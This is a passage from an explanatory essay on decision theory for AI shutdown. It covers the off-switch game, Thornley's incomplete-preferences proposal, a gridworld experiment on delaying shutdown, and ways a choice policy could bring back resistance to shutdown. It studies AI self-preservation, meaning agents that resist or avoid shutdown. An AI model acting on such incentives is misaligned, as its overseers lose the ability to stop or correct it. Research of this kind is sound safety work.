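|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 | 7 | 0 | act |
| Maximin | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | defer |
| Maximin | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.4 | −6 | −2 | 0 | switch itself off |
| Maximin | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | act or switch itself off |

A maximin agent is more willing to defer when it doubts its action, as long as it trusts the overseer. Doubt about the overseer makes it less willing, and in the last row it no longer defers. A robot that fetches coffee may be able to switch itself off harmlessly, but one that controls a ventilator could harm a patient by doing so.

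The result also doesn't require a credal set. In this game a lower p makes both acting and deferring worse, so a maximin agent with p between 0.5 and 0.9 chooses as a precise agent with p = 0.5 would. With ε = 0.2, maximality would permit an agent with this range to either act or defer, because acting is better when p exceeds 0.8. Its designers would have to add a rule that it defers when both are permitted.

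A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the overseer makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If this overseer errs 20% of the time when the stakes are 10, their formula gives an error rate of about 6% when the stakes are 20. That assumption may be too optimistic for a system whose most consequential plans are also the hardest for people to understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

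An overseer can also make a poor decision because they lack information the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines how this private information can give an AI assistant an incentive to avoid being shut down. In the simple game, private information has much the same effect as a higher ε.

Some apparent mistakes may come from how developers ask people for their preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers a person who has to choose between two answers that she can't compare. She may pick at random and choose differently the next time, which makes her look irrational to a robot that assumes she can rank everything. If she can't compare a tenth of the pairs she sees, she will contradict herself on about a twentieth of all the pairs when she sees them again.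 A robot that treats these reversals as errors will overestimate ε and have less reason to defer. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid the problem.

### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

An agent with imprecise beliefs can also have incomplete preferences itself. Under maximality or Bewley's theory, it has no preference between two options whenever its distributions disagree about which is better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed incomplete preferences as a way to stop agents resisting shutdown, but in his proposal the incompleteness does not come from imprecise beliefs.

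Thornley starts from a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its assumptions, which include transitive preferences, planning by predicting later choices and working backwards from them, and indifference to tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will try to keep it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Thornley also argues that an agent useful enough to be worth building will often have one of these preferences.

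He proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent prefers collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one coin in five steps, but has no preference between either outcome and collecting one coin in two steps. Indifference would not be enough, because an agent that was indifferent between a longer and a shorter run would prefer the longer one if it came with a single extra coin.

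Imprecise beliefs do not reliably produce this kind of gap. Suppose an agent gets 5 points if it shuts down now. If it stays on, it gets 10 points with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value of staying on is between 3 and 7, so under maximality the agent has no preference. But if the reward rises to 20 points, staying on is worth between 6 and 14, and the agent prefers it. The agent also prefers staying on if the reward remains 10 points but new data narrow the probability to between 0.6 and 0.7. A maximin agent has complete preferences, so it has no gap at all. Thornley's gap is meant to persist even when the agent knows exactly what each option will bring, because it concerns preferences, not beliefs.

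In a 2026 experiment that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on Thornley's earlier work by training agents to move around a small grid, collect coins and choose whether to press a button that delayed shutdown. They rewarded the agents for varying the length of their runs and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. The agents scored close to the maximum on both measures. But an agent that divides its runs evenly between two lengths still presses the delay button half the time, so the result is evidence only that it lacks a preference for staying on.

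Thorstad's main objection is that the agent performs worse. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Raising the reward for the long run increases the loss without limit. Some of this loss is intended, since designers who want an agent not to resist shutdown want it to give up the benefits of running longer. The objection is stronger for tasks where the user wants a longer run.

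He also points out that the theorem leaves out the information a shutdown request gives the agent. A system might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once a person asks, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. The off-switch game uses this reasoning, which depends on the same two conditions, that the system cares about what people want and trusts their judgement. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh it. That would not require a gap in the agent's preferences, but they acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data.

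### Trading down

One objection to incomplete preferences is that a sequence of choices could leave an agent with less than it started with, whereas in Elga's example of two bets the agent could only miss a certain gain. Suppose an agent has 0.45 and is offered, in exchange, a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens. It assigns the event a range of probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, so it has no preference between the ticket and the 0.45, and may accept. Someone then offers 0.40 for the ticket, and it may accept again for the same reason. If it accepts both offers, it loses 0.05, even though its preferences permitted each exchange.

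The agent can avoid this by evaluating the whole sequence. Ending with 0.40 is worse than keeping 0.45 under every distribution, so maximality rules out any plan that leads there. If the agent doesn't know which offers are coming, it can follow a simpler policy of refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up 0.45 for the ticket, it will refuse 0.40. An agent that satisfies Bewley's inertia assumption also avoids the problem, because it would never make the first exchange.

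These replies answer the charge that incomplete preferences must lead to losses, but they make the agent's choices depend on its history. Two agents with the same ticket and the same beliefs may respond differently to an offer of 0.40 because only one previously had 0.45. Elga's complaint about keeping to a plan applies here too, although engineers can build the policy into a system.

For an agent with Thornley's preferences, however, the policy could bring back some resistance to shutdown. Suppose the agent turned down a short run with 50 coins and chose a long run with 1 coin. If it can later switch to a short run with 49 coins, the policy requires it to refuse, because 49 coins is worse than the 50 it turned down. The agent would act as if it preferred to stay on. Designers could limit the policy to choices within a single task, but trades across tasks could then leave the agent with a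 worse option than one it had before.
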